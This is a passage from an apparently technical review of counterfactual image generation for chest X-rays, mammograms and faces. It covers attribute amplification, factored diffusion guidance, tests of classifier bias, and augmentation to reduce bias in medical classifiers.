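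They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random image with the attribute than to a random image without it, which is 50% by chance. Fine-tuning raised the AUC for the new race from 58.4% to 86.7% when they changed race, and the AUC for the new disease status from 72.4% to 98.2% when they changed disease. When they changed age, it reduced the average error in the predicted age from 10.1 to 6.6 years. Xia (2025), in *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, reports that this kind of fine-tuning works for attributes of the whole patient, such as sex, but that earlier research had not tried it on attributes of a single structure, such as the size of an organ.

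### How fine-tuning exaggerates the other attributes

Fine-tuning also raised the AUC for disease by 3.8 points when only the patient's sex had changed. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, showed that such increases can be a fault. They found that the predictors recognised the unchanged attributes more easily in counterfactuals than in real X-rays, and called this attribute amplification. For example, a healthy man's X-ray looked healthier than the original when redrawn as a woman's.

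The cause is the target that fine-tuning sets for the unchanged attributes. In their example, a patient has a mild effusion, and the disease predictor gives the real X-ray a probability of 0.65. The developer changes only the patient's race, but fine-tuning scores the new image on every attribute. For disease, the target is the recorded label, "effusion", which counts as a probability of 1. The loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of disease in the new image. It falls from 0.43 at p = 0.65 to 0.05 at p = 0.95, so the autoencoder learns to draw more fluid.

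The remedy is to replace this hard label with a soft one, the probability q that the predictor gave the real image. The standard loss for such a target is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

With q = 0.65, this loss has its minimum of 0.65 at p = 0.65 and rises to 1.08 at p = 0.95. It therefore discourages the autoencoder from changing the effusion. Attributes that the developer changes, and any that depend on them, keep their hard labels. The table shows the AUCs in per cent after a change of sex.

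| X-rays | Sex | Race | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.6 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Sex changed, no fine-tuning | 92.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Sex changed, hard labels | 99.8 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Sex changed, soft labels | 99.7 | 93.3 | 94.5 |

When sex was changed, soft labels reduced the exaggeration of disease from 3.6 points to 0.3, and the change of sex was no less successful. When disease was changed instead, hard labels raised the AUC for race by 3.5 points, while soft labels left it at 93.8%.

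Xia and colleagues also looked at how an existing disease classifier represented 1,000 test images. One direction in its internal representation separated patients by race. Adding or removing disease visibly moved white patients' X-rays along this direction with hard labels but not with soft labels.

Even with soft labels, the changed attribute becomes too obvious. After a change of race, the AUC for race was 98.7%, almost 5 points higher than for real images. Classifiers trained on the counterfactuals still did worse on real X-rays than classifiers trained on real ones, and no clinician had assessed the counterfactuals.

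### Changing an X-ray with a diffusion model

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the developer mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step t goes from 0 to T, α_t falls from 1 to about 0, so x_t changes from the clean image to almost pure noise. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise from x_t, t and the attributes c.

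To generate counterfactuals, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, use a deterministic procedure called DDIM. It adds no fresh randomness, so it can run in either direction. At each step it estimates the clean image and then mixes the predicted noise back in at the next level:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

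The three steps of a counterfactual are then:

1. Abduction: start from the real X-ray and run the procedure towards noise, using the patient's true attributes. The final x_T stands for everything about the image that the attributes do not explain.
2. Action: change the attribute, recompute any others that depend on it, and call the new set c̃.
3. Prediction: start from x_T and run the procedure back towards a clean image, using c̃ in place of c.

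In practice, the last step often changes the attribute too little. Developers therefore strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. During training, they sometimes hide all the attributes from the network, in half of the cases here, so that it also learns to predict noise without them. During generation, they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

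Here ∅ means the attributes are hidden, and ω is the guidance weight. Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary prediction for c̃, and setting ω = 3 triples the influence of the attributes.

### Why one weight strengthens every attribute

Guidance amounts to drawing images from an altered distribution:

$$p^{\omega}(x_t\mid \tilde c)\;\propto\; p(x_t)\,p(\tilde c\mid x_t)^{\omega}$$

The last factor measures how clearly the image shows the attributes in c̃. Suppose these are sex s, race r and disease d, and that they are independent of one another given the image. Then

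$$p(\tilde c\mid x_t)^{\omega}=p(s\mid x_t)^{\omega}\;p(r\mid x_t)^{\omega}\;p(d\mid x_t)^{\omega}$$

The developer wanted to strengthen only s, but race and disease have the same exponent, because c̃ contains the patient's complete set of attributes.

Consider again a patient with a mild effusion whose sex the developer changes. Suppose that, before taking the label into account, the model is equally likely to draw a faint effusion, for which the probability of disease is 0.65, or a marked one, for which it is 0.95. With ω = 1, the label "effusion" makes the marked version 0.95/0.65 ≈ 1.46 times as likely as the faint one. With ω = 3, the marked version is 1.46³ ≈ 3.1 times as likely. The effusion is therefore likely to grow, even though the developer meant to change only the patient's sex.

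This is a second source of amplification, besides fine-tuning with hard labels. It arises when the image is generated, so it can occur even if the causal graph is right and the training data are unbiased.

### Separate weights for changed and unchanged attributes

Xia and colleagues divide the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the changed attribute and everything that depends on it in the causal graph, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group has its own weight:

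$$p^{\omega}(x_t\mid \tilde c)\;\propto\; p(x_t)\,p(\tilde c_{\text{aff}}\mid x_t)^{\omega_{\text{aff}}}\,p(\tilde c_{\text{inv}}\mid x_t)^{\omega_{\text{inv}}}$$

Taking logarithms and then the gradient turns the product into a sum, which gives the rule for the predicted noise:

$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+\omega_{\text{aff}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tilde c_{\text{aff}})-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]+\omega_{\text{inv}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tilde c_{\text{inv}})-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

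To compute c̃_aff, the program blanks out the invariant attributes, and vice versa. It can do this because each attribute has its own block in the list of numbers the network receives. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining the diffusion model. In the example, a weight of 1.2 for disease would make the marked effusion about 1.6 times as likely as the faint one, even if the weight for sex were 3.

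The formula assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image x_t. Xia and colleagues support this by showing that the attributes are only weakly correlated in the data (0.12 between race and sex, −0.15 between race and disease). But attributes that are independent among patients can become dependent once the image is known. Suppose breast tissue and fluid can both cast a shadow over the lower lungs. If a blurred X-ray shows such a shadow, learning that the patient is a man makes fluid a more likely explanation. Strongly entangled attributes should go in the same group, which also gives them the same weight.

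### Results on X-rays, mammograms and faces

The tests used 1,500 chest X-rays, 1,000 mammograms and 1,000 portraits of celebrities. For the mammograms, the attributes were breast density and circular skin markers. The table compares a single weight of 3 for all attributes with separate weights of 3 for the changed attribute and 1.2 for the others. Each pair of numbers gives the change in AUC, in points, for the changed attribute and for one attribute that should have stayed fixed. Xia and colleagues measure these changes relative to the same model's images with a weight of 1.

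| Images | Changed / fixed attribute | One weight | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Sex / race | +7.5 / +17.3 | +7.6 / −1.1 |
| X-rays | Race / disease | +24.7 / +9.0 | +27.3 / +1.3 |
| X-rays | Disease / race | +17.8 / +15.5 | +18.8 / +1.0 |
| Mammograms | Skin marker / density | +7.8 / +7.3 | +8.3 / +1.4 |
| Mammograms | Density / skin marker | +34.4 / +5.3 | +35.2 / −1.3 |
| Faces | Smile / youth | +12.3 / +11.7 | +13.1 / −1.0 |
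| Faces | Youth / sex | +15.4 / +4.2 | +25.3 / −5.7 |

In the pictures made with one strong weight, changing breast density also added more circles on the skin, and making a woman smile could also make her look older and add glasses. Separate weights largely prevented these unintended changes.

Separate weights also improved reversibility. After disease was changed and then changed back, the average pixel error, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.244 with one weight and 0.154 with separate weights. It was 0.134 without extra guidance, so most of the remaining error does not come from guidance. The error fell less for sex, from 0.266 to 0.216. For smiles it fell from 0.263 to 0.177, and for skin markers from 0.042 to 0.029. Xia and colleagues did not test composition, because when no attribute changes, there is no obvious way to divide the attributes into groups. Any weight above 1 would also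 alter the image in such a test.

The last row of the table shows a different error. When the model made faces younger or older, their sex became less recognisable. Raising the weight for the fixed attributes can correct this, but not for all of them at once. With a weight of 2.5 for youth and 1.2 for the rest, the AUC for sex fell by 3.8 points and the AUC for smiling rose by 1.0. Raising the second weight to 1.5 brought the change for sex to +0.7 but the change for smiling to +4.9. Sex and youth were correlated in this collection (−0.33), although the method treated them as independent.

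### What the figure of 0.6 points measures

Xia and colleagues also compared their method with the autoencoders. When changing sex in X-rays, they report an off-target change of 0.6 points with separate weights, compared with 5.7 points for the autoencoder with soft labels, 9.0 for the autoencoder with hard labels and 10.7 for diffusion with one weight. They describe these figures as averages over the attributes that were meant to stay the same, but the figures match the changes for disease alone.

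The comparison also depends on the baseline, which is the disease AUC of only 88.8% for the diffusion model's images without extra guidance. The autoencoders' figures are their AUCs in the 2024 experiments minus this 88.8%. The next table adds a comparison with real X-rays, for which the AUC was 94.2% in the autoencoder experiments and 93.8% in the diffusion experiments.

| Method | Disease AUC after a change of sex | Change from unguided diffusion | Change from real X-rays |
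|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, hard labels | 97.8% | +9.0 | +3.6 |
| Autoencoder, soft labels | 94.5% | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| Diffusion, one weight | 99.5% | +10.7 | +5.7 |
| Diffusion, separate weights | 89.4% | +0.6 | −4.4 |

The last column is only approximate, because the two sets of experiments used different predictors and the diffusion experiments used a sample balanced by race. Still, it gives a different ranking. Separate weights add almost no distortion beyond what the diffusion model already introduces, but the soft-label autoencoder kept the disease closer to its appearance in real images.

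The factored method also needs recorded attributes and a causal graph drawn in advance, and the developer must find good weights by trial and error. It runs the network three times per step instead of twice. The network was trained with either all the attributes or none, never with the partly blanked lists that the method uses. Xia and colleagues noticed no harm from this, but warn that it could matter with more groups or stronger weights.

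### A trade-off between changing and preserving

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of generator on another public collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. Their own generator, RadCF, works on a compressed version of the image and uses flow matching, which learns a path between images and noise and follows it in one direction for abduction and in the other for prediction. The table shows how often separate classifiers recognised the new value of the changed attribute and the old value of the one meant to stay fixed.

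| Generator | Sex changed: new sex / old disease status | Disease changed: new status / old sex |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% / 66.5% | 99.1% / 77.1% |
| Diffusion | 74.3% / 85.4% | 33.8% / 97.7% |
| Flow on the full image | 81.8% / 88.7% | 49.7% / 97.7% |
| RadCF | 96.4% / 80.7% | 65.9% / 96.8% |

The autoencoder, which Xing and colleagues had fine-tuned with attribute predictors, almost always made the requested change but often altered the other attribute. It had only 8 million parameters, while RadCF had hundreds of millions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. Some of the apparent changes in disease are probably the classifier's mistakes, since its AUC on real X-rays was only 81% to 86%.

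All these generators assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the image. Xing and colleagues expect real data to violate this assumption, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues stress that any conclusion depends on the assumed graph. Xing and colleagues also tried another reasonable graph, in which an effusion affects the camera position, because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down. Under that graph, adding an effusion should sometimes also change the view. They describe a change of sex or age as a question about how the X-ray would look if the patient were of another sex or older.

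### Testing a classifier with generated X-rays

Xing and colleagues counted how often a classifier's answer changed when they altered the camera position in an X-ray. Jung and colleagues had run a similar test on faces. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which the link between position and disease ranged from absent to very strong. Changing the position altered 11% of the answers from the classifier trained without the link and 47% from the one trained with the strongest link. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it did not reveal that classifiers were relying on the camera position.

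Ma and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test of whether a classifier depends on a demographic attribute A, such as race. They first train a diffusion model that works on a compressed code Z of the image and receives A separately. An additional network removes information about A from the code, much as the adversary did for the census data. They then use the generated images to estimate two averages of the classifier's answer Ŷ:

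$$g(a,z)=\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid A=a,\,Z=z],\qquad h(z)=\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid Z=z]$$

The first is the average answer for images with code z and attribute a, and the second is the average for code z whatever the attribute. If the classifier ignores A, the two are always equal. The test compares E[Ŷ g(A, Z)] with E[Ŷ h(Z)] on separate data, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y g(A,Z)]-\mathbb{E}[\hat Y h(Z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(g(A,Z)-h(Z))^2\big]$$

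The right-hand side is zero only if g and h agree. Suppose that for some code, the classifier labels 60% of the images drawn for one group as diseased, and 40% for a second group of equal size. Then h is 50%, and the difference is 0.1² = 0.01. A t-test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The test was run on 100 classifiers for each of two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with self-reported race as the attribute. The reference measure was how often fixing the patient's race would leave a classifier's expected answer unchanged. The test's p-values followed this measure more closely than those of tests that compare error rates or rates of positive answers between groups. Among CheXpert classifiers for an enlarged heart and for consolidated lung tissue, the group tests flagged almost all the models that were largely invariant by this measure, and the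 new test did not.

On simulated data with known equations, the test also did better than the group comparisons. On real X-rays, the standard used to judge the test also depends on a learned code, so an error in the code could affect both the test and the standard. The test assumes that the code contains everything relevant except the attribute, and Ma and colleagues concede that they have not adequately shown this.

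### How amplification would distort such a test

Suppose a classifier responds only to fluid. A developer uses a generator to redraw a man's X-ray as a woman's, and the generator exaggerates the mild effusion in the original. The classifier's predicted probability of disease rises from 0.65 to 0.95, so a developer comparing the two results would wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on sex.

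Averaging over patients may hide this error because amplification makes sick patients look sicker and healthy patients look healthier. These opposite changes can cancel out, as they did for the brightened faces.

If the developer generates both versions of the image, as Ma and colleagues do when they estimate g, any exaggeration shared by both cancels out when they are compared. But if the generator exaggerates disease more in images of one group than in images of another, the difference will still look like bias in the classifier.

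Exaggerating a finding in both versions of an X-ray can also hide a real bias. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds of disease when the patient is a man. If a woman with a mild effusion has a predicted probability of 0.65, changing her sex in the image would raise it to 0.83. But if the generator exaggerated the effusion in both versions, the probability might be 0.95 for the woman and would then be 0.98 for the man. The measured effect of sex would shrink from 18 percentage points to 3.

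In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, the classifier that changed 11% of its answers was trained on data with no link between position and disease, so such faults may partly explain those changes. When RadCF changed the position, the separate disease classifier recognised the patient's original disease status in only 73% of the images. With ten classifiers, the researchers could use 11% as their baseline. A hospital testing a single finished classifier would first have to train a comparable one on unbiased data to know how many changed answers to expect from the generator alone.

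## Chest X-rays: whether training on the generated images reduces bias

A generator that preserves the other attributes is useful for training only if classifiers trained on its images become less biased. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by building a false link between sex and pleural effusion into a set of chest X-rays, training a generator on the biased set, and using its images to cancel the link. They also compared three ways of treating a patient's other variables when one changes, and compared altered versions of real X-rays with entirely new ones.

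### Three ways to treat the other variables

In the causal graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. Sex affects the image but has no link to the other three variables. Suppose a developer removes the effusion from a 70-year-old's X-ray.

- The deterministic strategy holds everything else fixed. The patient stays 70 and the lungs stay small, although the fluid that compressed them has gone.
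- The undirected strategy updates the other variables by association. It draws a new age and lung volume from those of people without an effusion, who are younger on average, so the patient may become 60.
- The causal strategy updates only what is downstream in the graph. The lungs expand, but the patient stays 70, because removing fluid does not make anyone younger.

With a for age, l for lung volume and p̃ for the new effusion status, the new values are

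$$\text{Deterministic:}\quad \tilde a = a,\;\; \tilde l = l$$

$$\text{Undirected:}\quad (\tilde a,\tilde l)\sim P(a,l\mid p=\tilde p)$$

$$\text{Causal:}\quad \tilde a = a,\;\; \tilde l = f_l(a,\tilde p,u_l)$$

where f_l is the equation for lung volume and u_l is this patient's noise term. The first strategy needs no knowledge of how the variables are related. The second requires knowing which are associated, and the third also requires the direction of each effect.

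The generator is a hierarchical autoencoder with an extra network that predicts missing labels, so it can also learn from X-rays with incomplete records. The design comes from Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024), *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*. They first train on labelled images alone, so that the predictions are fairly accurate before the generator relies on them. When only 10% of the labels were available, a separate classifier recognised the new disease status in altered X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.55 when the generator learned from labelled images alone.

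### Digits with a known answer

Nobody knows the true equations behind an X-ray, so Ibrahim and colleagues first used handwritten digits they had produced from their own equations. The variables were the digit, the thickness and brightness of its strokes, its colour and the background colour. They trained a generator with each strategy on each of four causal graphs.

In one graph, the background colour depended on the digit, and the digit's colour depended on the background. Changing the background should therefore change the digit's colour but not the digit. The first column of numbers shows the log-likelihood of the resulting colour under the true equations, so higher is better. The second shows how far the probability of the original digit fell.

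| Strategy | Digit's colour (should change) | Digit (should stay) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | −2.61 | 0 |
| Undirected | −0.65 | 0.13 |
| Causal | −0.66 | 0 |

The difference of 1.95 means that the causal strategy's colours were about seven times as probable as the deterministic strategy's. The zeros are guaranteed because neither strategy changes a cause of the altered variable. Across the four graphs, the causal strategy was always best or roughly tied for best. The deterministic strategy failed when the altered variable had effects, and the undirected strategy failed when that variable had causes.

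The causal strategy loses this advantage if the graph is wrong. In another set of digits, thickness affected brightness and brightness affected colour. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the data but reversed both arrows in the model. The causal strategy then did only as well as the worse of the other two in every comparison. Changing the brightness should change the colour but not the thickness. With the arrows reversed, the generator changes the thickness and keeps the colour, so it makes the errors of both other strategies. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a developer who is unsure of the graph may do better with one of the simpler strategies.

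### Linking sex to disease

The main experiment used chest X-rays from CheXpert. The graph did not prevent all unwanted changes. After a change in lung volume, a classifier gave the wrong effusion status for about 30% of the images, even with the deterministic and causal strategies, which were supposed to leave effusion unchanged.

The researchers selected X-rays to create links of different strengths between sex and effusion. At a strength of 90%, 90% of the men were healthy and 10% had an effusion, with the proportions reversed for women. They trained a generator on this biased set and produced one image for each real one, with the opposite proportions for each sex. In the combined set, half of the men and half of the women were healthy, so sex no longer predicted the disease. They then trained an effusion classifier on the combined set and tested it on real X-rays without the artificial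 link.

In discussing their results, they describe changing the disease rather than the sex, which gives the image a new label. Changing the sex and keeping the label would produce the same proportions, but the generator's mistakes would have different effects. If it fails to remove an effusion, the image is wrongly labelled "healthy". If it fails to change the sex, the label is still correct, but the image does not help to break the link between sex and disease.

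The table gives the classifier's average AUC over 21 combinations of link strength and share of labelled images. Without generated images, the average was 78.9%.

| Treatment of the other variables | Counterfactuals of real X-rays | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Updated by association | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Updated by the causal graph | 81.7% | 82.3% |

All six methods helped on average, but knowing the direction of the effects added at most 0.2 points to knowing the associations.

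The generated images probably helped mainly by giving the classifiers more to learn from, and by passing on what the generator had learned from unlabelled X-rays, rather than by removing bias. They also helped when sex and disease were unrelated in the training data. Averaged over the different shares of labels, strengthening the link between sex and disease from none to 95% reduced the AUC by 9.0 points without generated images. With the causal strategy, the reduction was 8.4 points for counterfactuals and 9.8 for fresh samples.

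The effect on bias is clearer when every image has its labels. In that case, the link lowered performance by 9.6 points without generated images, 8.7 with fresh samples and 7.3 with counterfactuals. Even then, the counterfactuals recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

### When sex and disease always coincide

In the most extreme test, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The classifier's AUC was 50.3% without generated images and between about 51% and 53% with them. Sex hardly predicts the disease in the test images, so a classifier that recognises only sex scores about 50%.

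The generated images cannot help because the data violate the overlap condition. They include no man with an effusion, so two extreme generators would fit them equally well:

- One attributes every visible difference to sex. Its "man with an effusion" looks like a healthy man. The classifier then learns from similar images with opposite labels, and nothing teaches it to recognise fluid.
- The other attributes every difference to the disease. Its "man with an effusion" looks like a woman with an effusion, so sex still predicts the label.

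The causal graph has separate variables for sex and disease, but it does not specify which parts of the image belong to which, so it does not solve the problem. Bender and colleagues made some progress with a similar problem in tissue images, but only with the help of a classifier trained on unbiased data.

A few patients who break the pattern make a large difference to the results. When 5% of the patients of each sex did so and all the images had labels, the AUC was 81.8% without generated images and 84.3% with causal counterfactuals.

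### Altered X-rays or new ones

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) had already used fresh samples to improve medical classifiers, without modelling relationships between the variables. Whether fresh samples or counterfactuals work better depends on how many labels are available. The next table shows the AUCs with the causal strategy, averaged over the four link strengths from none to 95%.

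| Share of labels available | No generated images | Counterfactuals | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| 1% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 81.0% |

Every counterfactual is a variation on one labelled patient, so if only 1% of the images have labels, the counterfactuals are based on few bodies and resemble one another. Fresh samples do not have this limit, because the generator can draw as many different bodies as needed. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how widely the two kinds of image spread out in the internal representation of an X-ray classifier and found that the fresh samples were more varied, especially when labels were scarce.

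Counterfactuals look more like real X-rays than fresh samples do, because each one keeps most of a real image. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, causal counterfactuals scored 1.7 and fresh causal samples scored 3.3. When many labels are available, the counterfactuals are varied enough for their realism to help.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a study of COVID-19 in chest CT scans, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 fresh samples, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. Mixing them with only 500 real images made the classifier worse, because the differences between generated and real images outweighed the small amount of real data. Mixing them with 40,000 real images raised the correlation between its predictions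 and the diagnoses from 0.78 to 0.85 on average, and from 0.17 to 0.31 in the group where the classifier did worst.

The order of training also mattered. A classifier trained first on the generated images and then on only 585 real ones reached 0.83 on average and 0.52 in the worst-served group. The comparison favors the method, though, because the generator was trained on 62,829 other real images with labels. These appear to be the same images later used to test the classifiers, so information about the test patients may have reached the classifiers through the generated images.

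### Why updating by association leaves a wider age gap

In CheXpert, patients with an effusion are 63.1 years old on average, and those without one are 58.7. A classifier can therefore use signs of age to predict effusion, and its accuracy may then differ between age groups. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest AUC across five age groups, although they had balanced the generated images only for sex.

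Suppose a developer reverses the disease status of every patient in a set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If ages stay fixed, the newly healthy patients average 63.1 years and the newly sick ones 58.7. When the original and generated patients are combined, the sick and healthy groups both average 60.9, and age predicts the disease less well. If the generator updates age by association, the newly healthy patients average about 58.7 and the newly sick ones about 63.1, so the original age difference remains. In practice, the undirected strategy exaggerated this difference, producing many young healthy patients and many old sick ones.

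The researchers trained generators and classifiers on biased CheXpert data with 10% of the labels, then tested the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR to see whether the results carried over to another hospital. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for counterfactuals and the second for fresh samples.

| Treatment of the other variables | AUC on MIMIC-CXR | Gap between age groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
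| No generated images | 87.3% | 8.7 |
| Held fixed | 89.1% / 89.2% | 6.2 / 5.5 |
| Updated by association | 89.4% / 89.0% | 7.7 / 7.0 |
| Updated by the causal graph | 89.7% / 89.2% | 6.7 / 5.2 |

All the generated images narrowed the age gap, but those updated by association narrowed it least. The images were designed to reduce the gap between the sexes, which started at only 2.1 points and fell to between 1.9 and 2.0.

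### Comparison with repeating the rare images

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their methods only with adding no images. A hospital could instead repeat its existing images of the rare combinations, which requires no generator. Xing and colleagues tested this when trying to stop an effusion classifier from relying on the camera position. They also tested ordinary augmentation, which crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases real images. All the enlarged training sets were the same size.

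In the most biased set, only 31 of 5,904 X-rays combined an effusion with the position that usually went with healthy patients. The table shows how often changing the position in a test image changed the classifier's answer, and the classifier's AUC on real and altered images.

| Images added | Answers that changed | AUC, real images | AUC, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 70.3% | 53.1% |
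| Rare combinations repeated | 46.8% | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 11.5% | 71.2% | 68.3% |

Training on counterfactuals made the classifier far less sensitive to the camera position but hardly more accurate on real X-rays. Repeating the rare images gave a slightly higher AUC on these X-rays, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. Repetition also reduced the gap in AUC between the two camera positions from 8.4 points to 3.0, while counterfactuals reduced it to 7.1. A developer who wants equal accuracy for groups might prefer the simpler method of repeating images, while one who wants each patient's result to stay the same when the camera position changes would choose counterfactuals.

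Xing and colleagues made the training images with one version of their generator, RadCF, and used another version to test the classifier, so that the classifier could not do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one version. But the two versions may share some faults.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, studied adding examples until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest one. They proved that, under certain conditions, this narrows the gap between groups in the share of true cases that the classifier finds. When the added examples are generated, as the data grow and the generator's errors shrink, the gap approaches the one that perfectly balanced real data would give. Exact balance may not give the best compromise between fairness and accuracy, so they choose how many examples to add by testing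 different mixtures on real examples.

### Pairing each X-ray with its counterfactual

*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses the information that an image and its counterfactual show the same patient. This information is lost when counterfactuals are added as separate training images. The paper's main aim was to make a model insensitive to which scanner took an image. Scanners differ in contrast, sharpness and processing, and a model may work poorly on images from a rare scanner.

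Contrastive learning trains a network to represent images before it learns any diagnosis. The standard method, SimCLR, makes two versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its brightness. The network turns them into lists of numbers z_i and z_j, and training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim measures how alike two lists are, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The loss falls when the lists for the two versions of one image become more like each other and less like the lists for other images. The network therefore learns to ignore whatever differs between the two versions.

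SimCLR trains a network to match two versions of the same image. In CF-SimCLR, Roschewitz and colleagues replace one version with a counterfactual that shows the image as if another scanner had taken it. SimCLR+ uses the same real and generated images but treats each counterfactual as unrelated to its original. On mammograms, a simple classifier could identify the scanner from the network's representation with 85% accuracy after ordinary SimCLR, 87% after SimCLR+ and 68% after CF-SimCLR. Adding the generated images lowered this accuracy only when training paired them with their originals.

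The pairing also improved diagnosis. The researchers kept the network fixed and trained a simple pneumonia classifier on top of it with 3,249 labelled X-rays. CF-SimCLR's AUC was 2.5 points higher than SimCLR's for one scanner and 0.6 points higher for the other. CF-SimCLR also improved breast density prediction by 4 to 6 points, with about 560 to 1,120 labels, on mammograms from a hospital that had supplied no images for the earlier training. The gains shrank with more labels, because a classifier with enough examples can learn a separate rule for each scanner.

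The method worked even with a mediocre generator. When the generator had trained only briefly, a scanner classifier recognised the intended scanner in 49% of its images, but networks trained with these images were still at least as good as those from SimCLR. Raising this share from 77% to 96% with further training improved the AUC on the rarest scanner by between 0.5 and 4 points, but made little difference on some other scanners. All these generators preserved the rest of the image well, which is essential because the network learns to ignore anything the generator changes, including signs of disease.

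The generator did not use disease labels, so the researchers could train it on unlabelled images. But without those labels, if one scanner mostly serves sicker patients, the generator could learn to add signs of disease when it changes the scanner. The pairing would then train the network to ignore those signs.

They also paired X-rays with counterfactuals of the other sex. The generator was less reliable here, with a classifier recognising the new sex in 77% of the images. With few labels, the AUC for women rose by 2 points on PadChest (the collection used for training) and by 5 points on CheXpert. Men's results also improved slightly on both. On a third collection, RSNA, the gap between the sexes narrowed partly because men's results worsened slightly, which researchers call levelling down.

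### When the labels themselves are biased

So far, the bias came from which patients were in the data, and the recorded diagnoses were the same for both groups. Bias can also come from doctors who overlook a disease more often in one group. *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation* (Uwaeze, Kulkarni and colleagues) simulated this by relabeling some pneumonia patients in one sex or age group as "no findings".

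They trained a GAN (StyleGAN3) on about 310,000 chest X-rays and searched its latent space for directions that changed age or sex, much as others had done for faces. For each attribute, they then made five versions of each training image by moving gradually along the direction, and gave every version the original image's label. They wanted each case to appear in the training set across the whole range of ages or sexes.

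Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women with pneumonia, and all the men are labeled correctly but all the women are labeled "no findings". A classifier trained on it can learn to report pneumonia only in men. Suppose the developer then adds a copy of each X-ray with the sex changed and the label kept. The copies of sick women look like sick men with the wrong label, and the copies of sick men look like sick women with the right label. The wrong labels are still there, but they are now spread evenly, so half of the images showing pneumonia in each sex are labeled "pneumonia". If the developer sets a low enough threshold for a positive answer, the classifier can still find sick patients of either sex, because half of the sick images have the "pneumonia" label and none of the healthy ones do.

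When all the pneumonia labels in the targeted group were wrong, training on the generated images reduced the average share of cases the classifiers missed from 48% to 37%. For the models trained on images with altered sex, the share missed fell by 29% in relative terms for women and 16% for men, and the difference between them shrank by 23%. Averaged over all rates of mislabelling, the disparity fell by 9%. The AUC was about the same with augmentation (0.79) as without it (0.77).

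When every label in the targeted age group was wrong, the share of missed cases fell by only 6% overall, but by about a quarter among people under 20 and over 80. But for people under 20, a separate measure of how strongly the mislabelling harmed the targeted group hardly improved, from 3.64 to 3.63.

Uwaeze and colleagues' method made the training set five to ten times larger, but they did not compare it with other ways of enlarging the set. They also did not report testing whether the edits preserved signs of pneumonia. The improvements also appeared on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but the generator had trained on CheXpert, so only MIMIC-CXR was new to both the generator and the classifiers.

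## Clinical notes rewritten as if by another caregiver

Doctors and nurses differ in how they write, and hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular staff. A classifier meant to recognise that condition from a patient's notes may therefore learn the writing style of the staff who usually treat it. It will then make more mistakes at another hospital, where other staff treat the condition. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, try to prevent this by generating versions of each note as other caregivers would have written it. The sensitive attribute A is the caregiver, and the label Y is the patient's condition.

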